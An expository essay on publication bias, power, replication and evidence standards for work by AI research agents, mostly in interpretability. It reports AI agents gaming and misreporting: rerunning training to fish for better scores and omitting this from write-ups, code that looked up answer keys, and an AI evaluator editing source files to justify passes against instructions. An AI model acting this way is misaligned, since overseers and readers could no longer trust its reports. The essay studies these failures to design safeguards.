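Suppose 20 agents each test whether ablating a certain attention head harms a model's arithmetic, and the head plays no part in arithmetic. Each agent fixes its analysis in advance, uses fresh prompts and runs a single test at the 5% level. On average, one of the 20 gets a significant result. If only that result becomes a paper, the literature contains one careful study with a false conclusion. A reviewer who read the agent's log would find nothing wrong, because the selection happened between studies.

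Missing studies can also lead a reader to the wrong conclusion. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true, tests detect a true effect half the time, and 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive. Each independent positive result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by $0.5/0.05 = 10$, and each negative result multiplies them by $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$. For a reader who finds two positive studies, the odds rise from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of 92%. If eight other agents tested the same claim and got negative results that the reader never saw, the correct probability is 6%.

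### Low power and missing results in neuroscience

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. Publication bias does more damage when power is low, because a small study reaches significance mainly when chance exaggerates the effect.

In 2013, Button and colleagues estimated the statistical power of neuroscience studies using 49 meta-analyses, which pool studies of the same question. They treated each pooled effect as the true one and calculated a study's chance of detecting it. The median was 21%. Nord, Valton and colleagues reanalysed the 730 studies in those meta-analyses in *Power-up* (2017) and got a similar median of 23%, but the fields differed widely. The median was 11% for studies that linked particular genes to a trait or disorder, 32% for brain imaging and 50% for psychology. Nord and colleagues concluded that low power is a serious problem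 in parts of neuroscience but far from universal.

Power can also be used to detect missing results, because the sum of every study's power is the expected number of significant results. For the 730 studies, that sum was 254, but 349 were significant. Either some negative results were never published or flexible analysis turned them positive, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. The pooled effects may also be too large because of missing studies, in which case the true power is lower and the excess is greater. These figures don't measure the share of findings that are false. Replication Index, a blog about replicability, points out that Button and colleagues did not estimate that share from the data.

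David, Ware and colleagues (2013), in *Potential Reporting Bias in fMRI Studies of the Brain*, instead checked whether larger fMRI studies report more foci, the points where activity peaks. They should, because larger studies can detect weaker effects. Across 1,778 datasets from 94 meta-analyses, the correlation between the number of participants and the number of foci was 0.005. The median study had 13 participants and reported eight foci. Studies that reported more than 40 foci typically had fewer than 25 participants, while those with more than 45 participants always reported fewer than 25 foci. The meta-analyses did show the expected pattern, with a correlation of 0.62.

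Small studies with few foci may have gone unpublished, or researchers may have analysed small samples more flexibly. A harmless effect may also contribute, because neighbouring clusters of activity can merge into one in a larger sample, and some researchers list only three foci per cluster.

Positive results also dominate the literature on sex differences in the brain. *Potential Reporting Bias in Neuroimaging Studies of Sex Differences* examined 179 fMRI studies and found only 17 whose abstracts did not highlight a difference. With 32% power, about a third of single tests would detect a difference even if every difference were real. A study that tests many brain regions has more chances to find one, but a success rate of about 90% is still implausible for such small samples.

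### How many positive findings are true

Let $\pi$ be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and $\alpha$ the error rate, the share of false hypotheses that still give a positive result. Then

$$\text{share of positives that are true} = \frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1 - \pi) \times \alpha}$$

If 10% of 1,000 hypotheses are true, tests with 50% power detect 50 of the 100 true effects. At a 5% false positive rate, the tests also produce 45 false positives from the other 900 hypotheses, so 50 of the 95 positive findings (53%) are true. The table shows how this percentage changes with the assumptions.

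| Case, with 1,000 hypotheses | Power | Error rate | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of hypotheses true | 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Same, with low power | 21% | 5% | 21 | 45 | 32% |
| 1% of hypotheses true | 50% | 5% | 5 | about 50 | 9% |
| Illustration: 10% true, selective analysis | 90% | 54% | 90 | 486 | 16% |

The last row is an illustration, not an estimate for any real literature. Its error rate is the lowest of the four Gunsilius and colleagues measured in simulated trials without effects, and its 90% power is an assumption. An agent that tries many analyses will find more true effects, here 90 instead of 50, but it also reports 486 false ones.

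An agent can often raise the statistical power of its tests by using more prompts. The simulated tests in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* had 78% power with 16 observations in each group, 46% with eight and 22% with four.

Publication bias hides the negative results, 905 of them in the first row. It does not by itself change the percentages in the last column, which already count only positive findings. But a reader who sees only the 95 positive findings can't tell whether they came from 1,000 hypotheses, in which case about half of the findings are false, or from 190 hypotheses that were all true.

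### Two expectations about agents

Agents could make the problem worse because their experiments cost so little. Under the assumptions in the first row, a laboratory that tests 20 hypotheses a year gets about one false positive, while one whose agents test 20,000 gets 900. The share of positives that are true stays the same if the extra hypotheses are as plausible as the old ones, but nobody can read so many results, and people will tend to pick the most striking. If the extra hypotheses are less plausible, the share also falls, as in the third row.

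The developer of a research agent can also hide the agent's failures. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many papers to blind peer review, report the acceptances and never disclose the rest. If each paper had an independent 5% chance of acceptance, 50 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 92% of the time. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* discloses that its agents failed on three of the four research ideas they worked on. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, and someone who read only that paper would have seen one success in one attempt.

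Language models may also favor positive claims when they choose what to test. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that language models generated from the scientists' own preprints. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the prediction that an effect does not exist, while humans did so more freely. An analysis of 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 found that null claims fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, though the timing doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the fall. The scientists who rated the ideas came from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, where a null claim may mean something different from a failed search for a circuit.

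Agents might instead reduce publication bias. Researchers often leave negative results unpublished because writing them up takes weeks and earns little credit. An agent can write the report in minutes, and its log already records what it did. If effort was the main obstacle, published negative results should become much more common.

### A community of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by the company alphaXiv and academic collaborators, tested this on a large scale. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms for twelve weeks and posted 936 studies. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or probed open language models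 with up to 14 billion weights, so the work was fairly close to interpretability.

About 212 of the studies (22.6%) reported support for their main hypothesis. In this community, negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and agents cited them just as often. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before the studies came out, posting 32 corrections in total. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

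These results support the hopeful expectation, at least where negative results earn credit. But the 22.6% is a share of posted studies. According to Maier, the public archive holds manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs, so it omits any experiment that an agent dropped without posting or discussing it. The success rate for everything the agents tried therefore can't be calculated from the archive.

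The preprint also compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints. Two Gemini models rated both sets without seeing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agent studies scored 2.08 points higher for matching claims to evidence and 2.01 higher for experimental rigour, but 0.39 lower for novelty. Their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

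A second comparison covered continual learning, the problem of training a model on new tasks without losing old skills. Of 166 human papers, 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of 125 agent studies. However, the human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which tend to prefer methods that work, while the agent studies had not been filtered this way. The 65-point gap therefore reflects both a difference in research ability and publication bias in the human papers.

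### Null results that claim too much

Publishing negative results helps only if the reports describe them correctly. Maier reports that 68% of 552 abstracts with null results in the agents' archive presented a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed.

A null result is stronger evidence against an effect when the study has more statistical power. Suppose half of the hypotheses in a field are true, and studies have 21% power and a 5% false positive rate. Of 1,000 tests, 395 would miss a real effect and 475 would correctly find nothing. After a null result, the chance that the effect exists would still be $395/870 \approx 45\%$, down from 50%. With 95% power, it would fall to 5%.

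An agent can avoid this mistake by reporting which effects its data rule out. Suppose ablating a head lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 5. The agent can say that a loss of more than 5 points is unlikely, but not that the head has no effect.

Some of the agents' negative findings came from broken experiments. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A reader who saw only the graph would have mistaken these errors for a finding about models.

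### Referees who read and referees who run code

In the last week, one of the laboratories founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as editors and referees. According to Maier, it handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. It flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of submissions.

Most of the referees read only the text. They caught the known flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which stated the limitation openly. If a journal received equal numbers of both, only 11 of every 21 of these objections (52%) would concern a flawed draft. A journal that relied on these referees would also give agents little reason to disclose a weakness, since they would get nearly the same review if they hid it.

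Reading the code was far more informative. When the referees paused because their API credit had run out, the editor agent examined the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found serious mismatches between the code and the claims in all three. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the accuracy reported in that paper fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

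The referees' criticisms were still useful as a list of things to test. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the submitted data. Major criticisms overturned the headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and minor ones in 24 of 120 (20%). An editor who checked only the major criticisms would therefore have missed almost a quarter of the overturned conclusions.

These results also cast doubt on the comparison with human preprints, because the two Gemini judges read only text. All 21 text-only judging setups the journal tried on hosted models failed a simple check involving text with scrambled words.

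### Failed ideas in two tests of research agents

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of API credit, and the papers' authors graded the results. One question was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables, such as spreadsheets, has changed from the data it was built for. The other was about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them.

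The agents began with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results when tests failed. Seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick results. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the code and the raw model calls and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

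The negative results were weak, however. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the deadline. It tested them on real tables, but most of the changes to the data were artificial. It then argued that the model's internal signals could not be used to build a detector. An AI reviewer had warned that the failure of six hand-designed statistics could not establish this, and Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called the conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy. The original authors clearly rejected both papers.

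The task may have encouraged this outcome. The agents had to produce a paper and could not answer that the question remained open, so writing up a negative finding was the easiest way to finish. Some collaborators compared the early retreat to reward hacking, which means gaming a measure of success instead of doing the task. Both agents also gave extra weight to the most lenient AI reviewer and cited its favourable verdict on an early draft in their final reports.

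The research group Epoch AI saw agents hide failure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's achieved none.

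Both models reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance differences in the scores. With ten runs of a useless method, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both models also described their methods' mechanisms in detail, although those mechanisms had little effect. Both barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

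When Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the task on tables, it instead registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. This may be because they asked for a paper, which could include a negative result, whereas a negative result could not provide the higher score Epoch asked for. The tools and instructions also differed, and there were only a few runs, so the cause is uncertain. Still, an agent that reports its failures honestly on one task may not do so on another.

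### More papers and a limit on submissions

Publication bias depends partly on how many results compete for readers' attention. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap response to AI and said that moderators were seeing more papers that were thin and narrow in scope. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October.

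A cap on papers protects moderators' time, but it could make publication bias worse. Suppose a researcher's agents complete 50 studies in a month and five are positive. Without a cap, the researcher could post all 50. With a cap of two, the researcher will probably choose two of the five positive studies, and the 45 negative ones will go unpublished. The agents can still run all 50 studies because the cap doesn't limit experiments.

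One way around this is to put many results into a single paper. An agent that tests 50 attention heads could post one table with all 50 effects and their standard errors, which would use only one submission. Agents could also record negative results in a database, which would use no submissions.

### A registry of every run

A registry records studies when they start, so readers can count those that never led to a paper. For an interpretability agent, each entry would list the question, the network, the planned test and the time. The system would add the outcome automatically when the run ended. A published claim would link to every registered run on the same question. In the example with ten tests of one claim, the reader would see the eight negative results and arrive at 6% instead of 92%.

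*No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents that partly addresses publication bias. Software enforces the rules, and there is no editor-in-chief. Agents earn the right to publish by writing adequate reviews. Every submission, review and decision goes into a log that anyone can download, so rejected papers remain visible. But the log starts when an agent submits a paper, so the eight agents that found nothing and submitted nothing would not appear in it.

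To capture every run, a registry has to be connected to the computers the agents use. A company can do this on its own cluster by refusing to start any job that has no registry entry. Unrecorded runs remain possible with a small open model, just as they are under preregistration.

The registry also needs a rule for what counts as a run. If one entry called "training experiment" covered all of Fable's reruns, readers would not know that the final score was the best of several. If every restart after a crash counted as a failed test, the record would make the claim look weaker than it is. Each entry should record whether the experiment finished, and a negative result should count only if it did. The agents that plotted rate-limit errors show that someone needs to check this against the output files.

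### Accepting a study before its results exist

In results-blind acceptance, reviewers judge the question and the methods before the researcher has any results. If they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researcher follows the plan. Journals call such papers Registered Reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* argues for them in preclinical neuroscience, where low power causes studies to miss real effects and makes more of their significant results false.

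This removes an agent's reason to prefer a positive result. It also addresses the weak negative results that Kirgis and colleagues saw, because reviewers can demand enough data before they approve the study. Reviewers of the study by the agent working on tables could have required real changes in the data and a stated effect size that the test had a 90% chance of detecting. They could also have limited any negative conclusion in advance to the six statistics the agent planned to test.

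If agents get equal credit for negative results, the research plan also has to set a minimum statistical power. Otherwise, an agent can get the same reward for a quick null result as for a difficult discovery, which gives it an incentive to run small tests and stop. The plan also has to let the agent report that a question remains open.

Results-blind acceptance also needs a second review after the experiment. A referee who reads only the paper could confirm that it describes the planned analysis, but could not tell whether the code had looked up the answers. The journal should run the submitted code, compare its output with the reported numbers and check the registry for extra runs. Because this takes more work than reading a manuscript, a journal could reserve the full process for claims that others intend to build on and send exploratory findings to a public database.

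## Independent replication

When a journal reruns an agent's code, it can confirm that the code produces the numbers in the paper. The conclusion can still be wrong, because a mistaken analysis gives the same mistaken numbers every time. To find such a mistake, a second study has to differ from the first, and which mistakes the second researcher can find depends on what they change.

### Four ways to repeat a study

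Researchers use conflicting names for repeat studies. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results from new data. The Association for Computing Machinery adopted nearly the opposite meanings in 2016. Describing what the second researcher did is clearer than using either term alone.

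| What the second researcher does | Can catch | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the original code on the original prompts | Missing files, code that fails, reported numbers that the code does not produce | A bug or circular analysis, which gives the same result again |
| Writes new code from the description and uses the original prompts | Bugs in the original code, steps missing from the description | A result that depends on those particular prompts |
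| Tests the claim on new prompts | Effects that selection has inflated, claims that hold for only one type of sentence | A wrong explanation that predicts the same results |
| Tests the claim on another model | General claims that are true of only one network | An error in a claim about one particular head |

Repeating a circular analysis on the same data reproduces its error. In the earlier example, the top ten of 1,000 components with no true effect averaged about 2.7 standard errors. A colleague who reruns the code on the same prompts gets 2.7 again, and so does one who writes new code from the description, because the description includes the step that picks the top ten. The average falls to about zero only when those same ten components are measured on new prompts.

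To expose the error, the second researcher has to test the original ten components on new prompts. Repeating the whole search on new prompts will again produce ten components with an average effect of about 2.7, and someone who compares only the averages will report a successful replication. But the two sets will have almost no components in common, since two random sets of ten out of 1,000 share only 0.1 components on average.

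### New sentences and new models

New prompts can also reveal a fault in the method. In the published account of the Mary and John task, GPT-2 Small finds the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the other one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested sentences that repeat both names, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives someone a drink. The published algorithm should fail on these sentences, but the model still chose "Mary" over "John" about 89% of the time.

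They then divided the circuit's preference for the right name by the full model's, so a ratio of 1 would be a perfect match. The ratio was 0.895 on the original sentences, 1.285 when "Mary" appeared twice, and 2.586 when "Mary" appeared three times. On the new sentences, the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the model it was supposed to explain.

This happened because researchers isolate a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values, which here cut off every input to the repetition-detecting heads except the one from the second "John". The heads could therefore detect only the repetition of the wrong answer. In the original sentences "John" is the only repeated name, so rerunning the original study would never have shown the problem. The list of heads generalized better than the algorithm did, since Nainani and colleagues found all the same heads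 when they searched for circuits on the new sentences.

A failed test on another model is harder to interpret. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-2's circuits for this task depend strongly on the order of the names, while Pythia's depend more on the wording. A claim that fails in Pythia may still be true of GPT-2, but the failure counts against the broader claim that language models in general do the task this way.

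### How well agents repeat published work

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. It fixed each result and its tolerance in advance, and a separate language model graded each attempt from its logs and outputs.

| What the original authors had released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
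| Code and data | 27% |
| Data but no code | 15% |

The agents sometimes overstated and sometimes understated their own success. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and the audit found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the audit found 27. In nine of the 400 attempts, the agent mainly repeated a number that came with the released files. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and stronger agents may do better.

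With success rates this low, an agent's failure to reproduce a result is only weak evidence against the result. Suppose an agent has a 41% chance of reproducing a sound result and never reproduces an unsound one. If the result had a 50% chance of being sound before the attempt, a failure lowers that chance only to $0.59/(0.59 + 1) \approx 37\%$.

Agents did better in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), which used 48 social-science papers that people had already reproduced. For each paper, the agents received the data and a description of the methods, but not the paper itself, its code or its results. With the three best agents, 85% to 91% of the estimates had the same sign as the originals, which is easier to achieve than matching their values. Most discrepancies arose because the papers had not fully described their methods, so writing new code tests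 the description as well as the result.

### Thirty interpretability studies

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) applied several of these checks to interpretability research. They built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that runs on Claude Code, and tested it on three groups of ten studies. In the first group, an AI agent tested a hypothesis from an established paper, such as the account of the Mary and John task. In the second, an agent had to form its own hypotheses about an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The third group was code that human researchers had released with their papers, including the code for ROME.

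MechEvalAgent examined the plan, code, data and report of each study and gave a pass or fail on each item of a checklist covering three areas:

- Coherence: the conclusions match the results, the code follows the plan, the effects are large enough to matter, and the report includes error bars or a statistical test.
- Reproducibility: the code runs and computes what the description says. A fresh session of the same language model then repeats the study without seeing the report, and its results have to fall within 5% of the originals.
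- Generalizability: the finding holds for at least one example on a new model and one new input, and any new method works on a similar task. The evaluator gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or input.

More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These rates are high partly because MechEvalAgent ran three times and an item passed only if it passed every time. Some items were also minor, such as whether the code contained duplication. On average, studies passed 75% to 79% of the individual checks. The check for error bars and statistical tests was more serious, and all 20 agent-written studies failed it, compared with four of the ten human ones.

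Three human experts then evaluated the studies with the same checklist and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 that the experts had not. Some of the 51 may be differences of interpretation. For example, MechEvalAgent marked copied blocks of code as redundant, but the experts usually did not.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. For comparison, two reviewers who each passed 75% of checks at random would agree on $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 \approx 63\%$ of them. Agreement fell to about 45% when MechEvalAgent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. In both cases it marked too many items as failed, much as the text-only referees at the agent-run journal objected to corrected drafts.

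### A metric that moved from 0.66 to 0.72

In one study, an agent looked for the circuit that completes acronyms. It reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well the circuit worked. When MechEvalAgent repeated the study, it found an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72. The same discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs.

The original code calculated the correlation on only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. The human expert did not notice the problem, and rerunning the original code would not have revealed it either, because the code would have used the same 20 examples and given 0.66 again.

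The discrepancy does not show that the circuit was wrong. If the metric is an ordinary correlation across examples, its standard error with 20 examples is roughly 0.1, so a gap of 0.06 could easily arise by chance. The full dataset also gave the better score, so the agent does not seem to have picked the examples to make its result look better. But a reader of the report would have thought that the 0.66 came from much more data than it did.

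The evaluator found other errors by comparing each report's claims with its own numbers. An agent studying the Mary and John task wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In a study of how models handle unanswerable questions, ablating the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

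Chenhao Tan, who worked on MechEvalAgent, described similar failures in 2025. Some agents claimed ablation studies that did not appear in their code. Others claimed causal validation after running only non-causal checks. Rerunning the code might not expose either problem, since it may run correctly and produce every number in the report. The reviewer has to look for each claimed experiment in the code.

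### Limits of the evaluation

The three experts co-wrote the paper. Only one of them judged each study, so the results can't show how often two experts would have disagreed, which a reader needs to know to judge whether 80% agreement is good. The experts also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's output above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own group's system.

Bai and colleagues noticed that the evaluator, MechEvalAgent, sometimes avoided negative verdicts. In early runs, it sometimes edited a study's source files to justify a pass, even though it was told not to edit them. Stricter prompts and file restrictions mostly stopped this, but the evaluator still occasionally altered code that it was supposed to copy and run unchanged.

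The replication step also used the same language model in a fresh session. That session had no access to the earlier conversation or the report, but it had the same weights and therefore the same gaps in knowledge and tendencies. Since Claude Opus 4.1 could list the name mover heads from memory, two Claude agents that each "discover" those heads may both be recalling the same paper.

Repeating a study with the same model reduces some errors. If each agent samples its own prompts independently, averaging the results reduces the chance error from the choice of prompts. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake that every agent makes, such as taking an ablation result as proof of a mechanism.

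### How much several agents' agreement is worth

If two judges are each wrong on 10% of questions, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is $p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$, where $p$ is each judge's error rate. With a correlation of 0.56, this is about 6%.

The same reasoning shows how many independent judges a larger panel is worth. If $n$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

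$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

An average over $k$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal and solving for $k$ gives

$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.44) \approx 2$ independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above $1/0.44 \approx 2.3$.

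*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two votes. The correlation of 0.44 comes from a test in which the judges chose the better of two answers. On the main dataset, where they judged how two sentences relate logically, the correlation was 0.391 and the panel was worth 2.18 votes. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in that dataset and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous.

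Using models from different companies helped surprisingly little. Kohli found that the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

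*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much information as 1.41 independent votes. Six leading models were worth 1.88 votes, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.83. Although the larger panel provided more independent information, its majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 91.5% compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

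These studies used short questions with fixed answers. Agents that replicate a circuit study make many more decisions, so their errors could be more or less correlated than the errors in these studies. Researchers could measure the correlation by giving the agents benchmarks with planted answers and recording which ones multiple agents get wrong.

### What independence would require

The replicating agent should run on a different model family from the original agent. This may do little to reduce the correlation between the two agents' errors, so the evaluator should choose the model by its measured errors rather than by which company made it. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. A small model may be too weak to carry out a replication, but it could still review one.

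The replicator also should not see the original report. In early versions of their system, Kohler and colleagues found that agents that could see the results often copied them. They solved this by extracting the methods from each paper, blanking out every number in the results tables, and auditing which files the agents opened. A replicator of a circuit study could receive the prompt format, the metric and the ablation method, but not the effect sizes. The replicator may still remember a published result from its training data, so the safest test uses a finding that appeared after that data ends.

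Fresh data means prompts that neither agent has used, ideally from someone other than the original agent. Each replicator should also work alone, because Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that AI agents often copy cheating from their teammates.

The replicator's reward should not depend on whether it confirms the claim. Rewarding an agent for either confirmations or refutations gives it a reason to find them. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers of a 2026 challenge in which agents reproduced conference papers rechecked every claimed refutation. A fairer arrangement would mix in studies that the evaluator knows to be sound or flawed, and reward correct verdicts on those.

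### Humans in the loop

People have different blind spots from language models. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as nine AI judges were worth on the same questions. In one of the 20 problems that only the human experts found in the interpretability studies, a report presented an effect of +0.13 as a general result when it came from a single translation task. People may also be needed to decide what the test should be. Tan notes that even human reviewers disagree about whether a finding "generalizes" when it holds in another model, on another task or only as a broad idea.

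The main argument against relying on people is that they take longer. The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per study, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes on the agent-written studies and about an hour on the human ones. At 2.2 hours each, checking the 936 studies that agents posted in twelve weeks would take one person more than 2,000 hours, about a full working year. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, estimate that they would need months to review the results their agents produced in a few weeks in optimisation theory and physical science. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

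People also make mistakes that an evaluator with access to the code can correct. One expert criticised an agent for switching to a larger version of GPT-2 without a reason. The code showed that the agent switched only after the first model failed to load.

A compromise is to send a study to a person only when the AI evaluator's repeated runs disagree, since Bai and colleagues suggest that such disagreement is a useful warning sign. This would save time but miss the errors that every run shares, which are the ones a human check is most valuable for catching. People would therefore also need to check a random sample of the studies on which all the runs agreed.

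## Standards for accepting an agent's claim

Stronger claims from an agent should require more evidence, because an experiment that amply supports a modest claim can be poor evidence for a more ambitious one.

### A ladder of claims

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Adding a level for unconfirmed leads gives a five-level scale.

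| Level | What the agent asserts | Evidence it should need |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Something here is worth following up | A result that the code reproduces, and a log of everything else the agent tried |
| Description | The component behaves this way on texts of this kind | Fresh prompts from someone else, including near misses, and an effect size with its standard error |
| Prediction | The pattern will hold on new kinds of text | A test fixed in advance, and a better score than null models and simple baselines |
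| Causal claim | Changing the component changes the answer in a specific way | Interventions, with controls that the evaluator has tuned equally hard |
| Full mechanism | The network produces the answer by these steps | Interventions for which rival explanations predict different answers, repeated searches that agree, and independent replication |

In an invented example, an agent studies how a language model answers "Anna is not hungry. Is Anna hungry?" and reports that one attention head "handles negation".

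The agent's lead is that the head puts 60% of its attention on "not" when the model reaches the end of the question. An evaluator reruns the code and reads the log, and rejects the claim if the code gives a different number or the log contains no such experiment. If the log shows that the agent looked at 500 heads and picked the most striking one, the finding still counts as a lead, but the 60% is probably too high.

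As a description, the claim is that the head attends to "not" in short statements about people. To test this, someone else writes 200 new statements, some with a different word in place of "not", such as "Anna is now hungry". If "now" gets as much attention as "not", the head is responding to the word's position, and the description is wrong.

The prediction is that a probe on the head's output can detect negation however it is phrased. The new prompts express negation with "never", "nobody" and "fails to". The claim fails if the probe's accuracy falls to chance on these prompts, or if a probe on a network whose layers have random weights does just as well.

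To test the causal claim, the evaluator takes the head's output from "Anna is hungry. Is Anna hungry?" and patches it into the run on the version with "not". Suppose this closes 40% of the gap between the model's scores for "No" and "Yes". If patching control heads closes about as much, the evaluator does not accept the claim.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that the choice of control can change the conclusion drawn from an experiment. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, but the models rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their answers. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the network still used the hint while explaining. In one model, a direction in the activations accounted for 95% of the variation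 in the hint, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on random directions with similar geometry. However, a direction fitted to scrambled hints by the same procedure produced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the hint said, which the comparison with random directions alone would not have revealed.

The agent's strongest claim is that the head carries the negation to the end of the prompt, where later layers combine it with the question. Alternatively, the head may carry the finished answer, "No". To separate the two explanations, the evaluator runs "Anna is hungry. Is it false that Anna is hungry?", where the right answer is also "No", and patches in the head's output from the original prompt. The answer should change to "Yes" if the head carries the negation and stay "No" if it carries the finished answer. If the answer stays "No",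 the agent's mechanism fails. A change to "Yes" would support the claim about the head, but it wouldn't test the claim about later layers.

A claim that fails the test for one level can still be accepted at the level below. For example, if the head fails the causal test, it may still reliably indicate negation.

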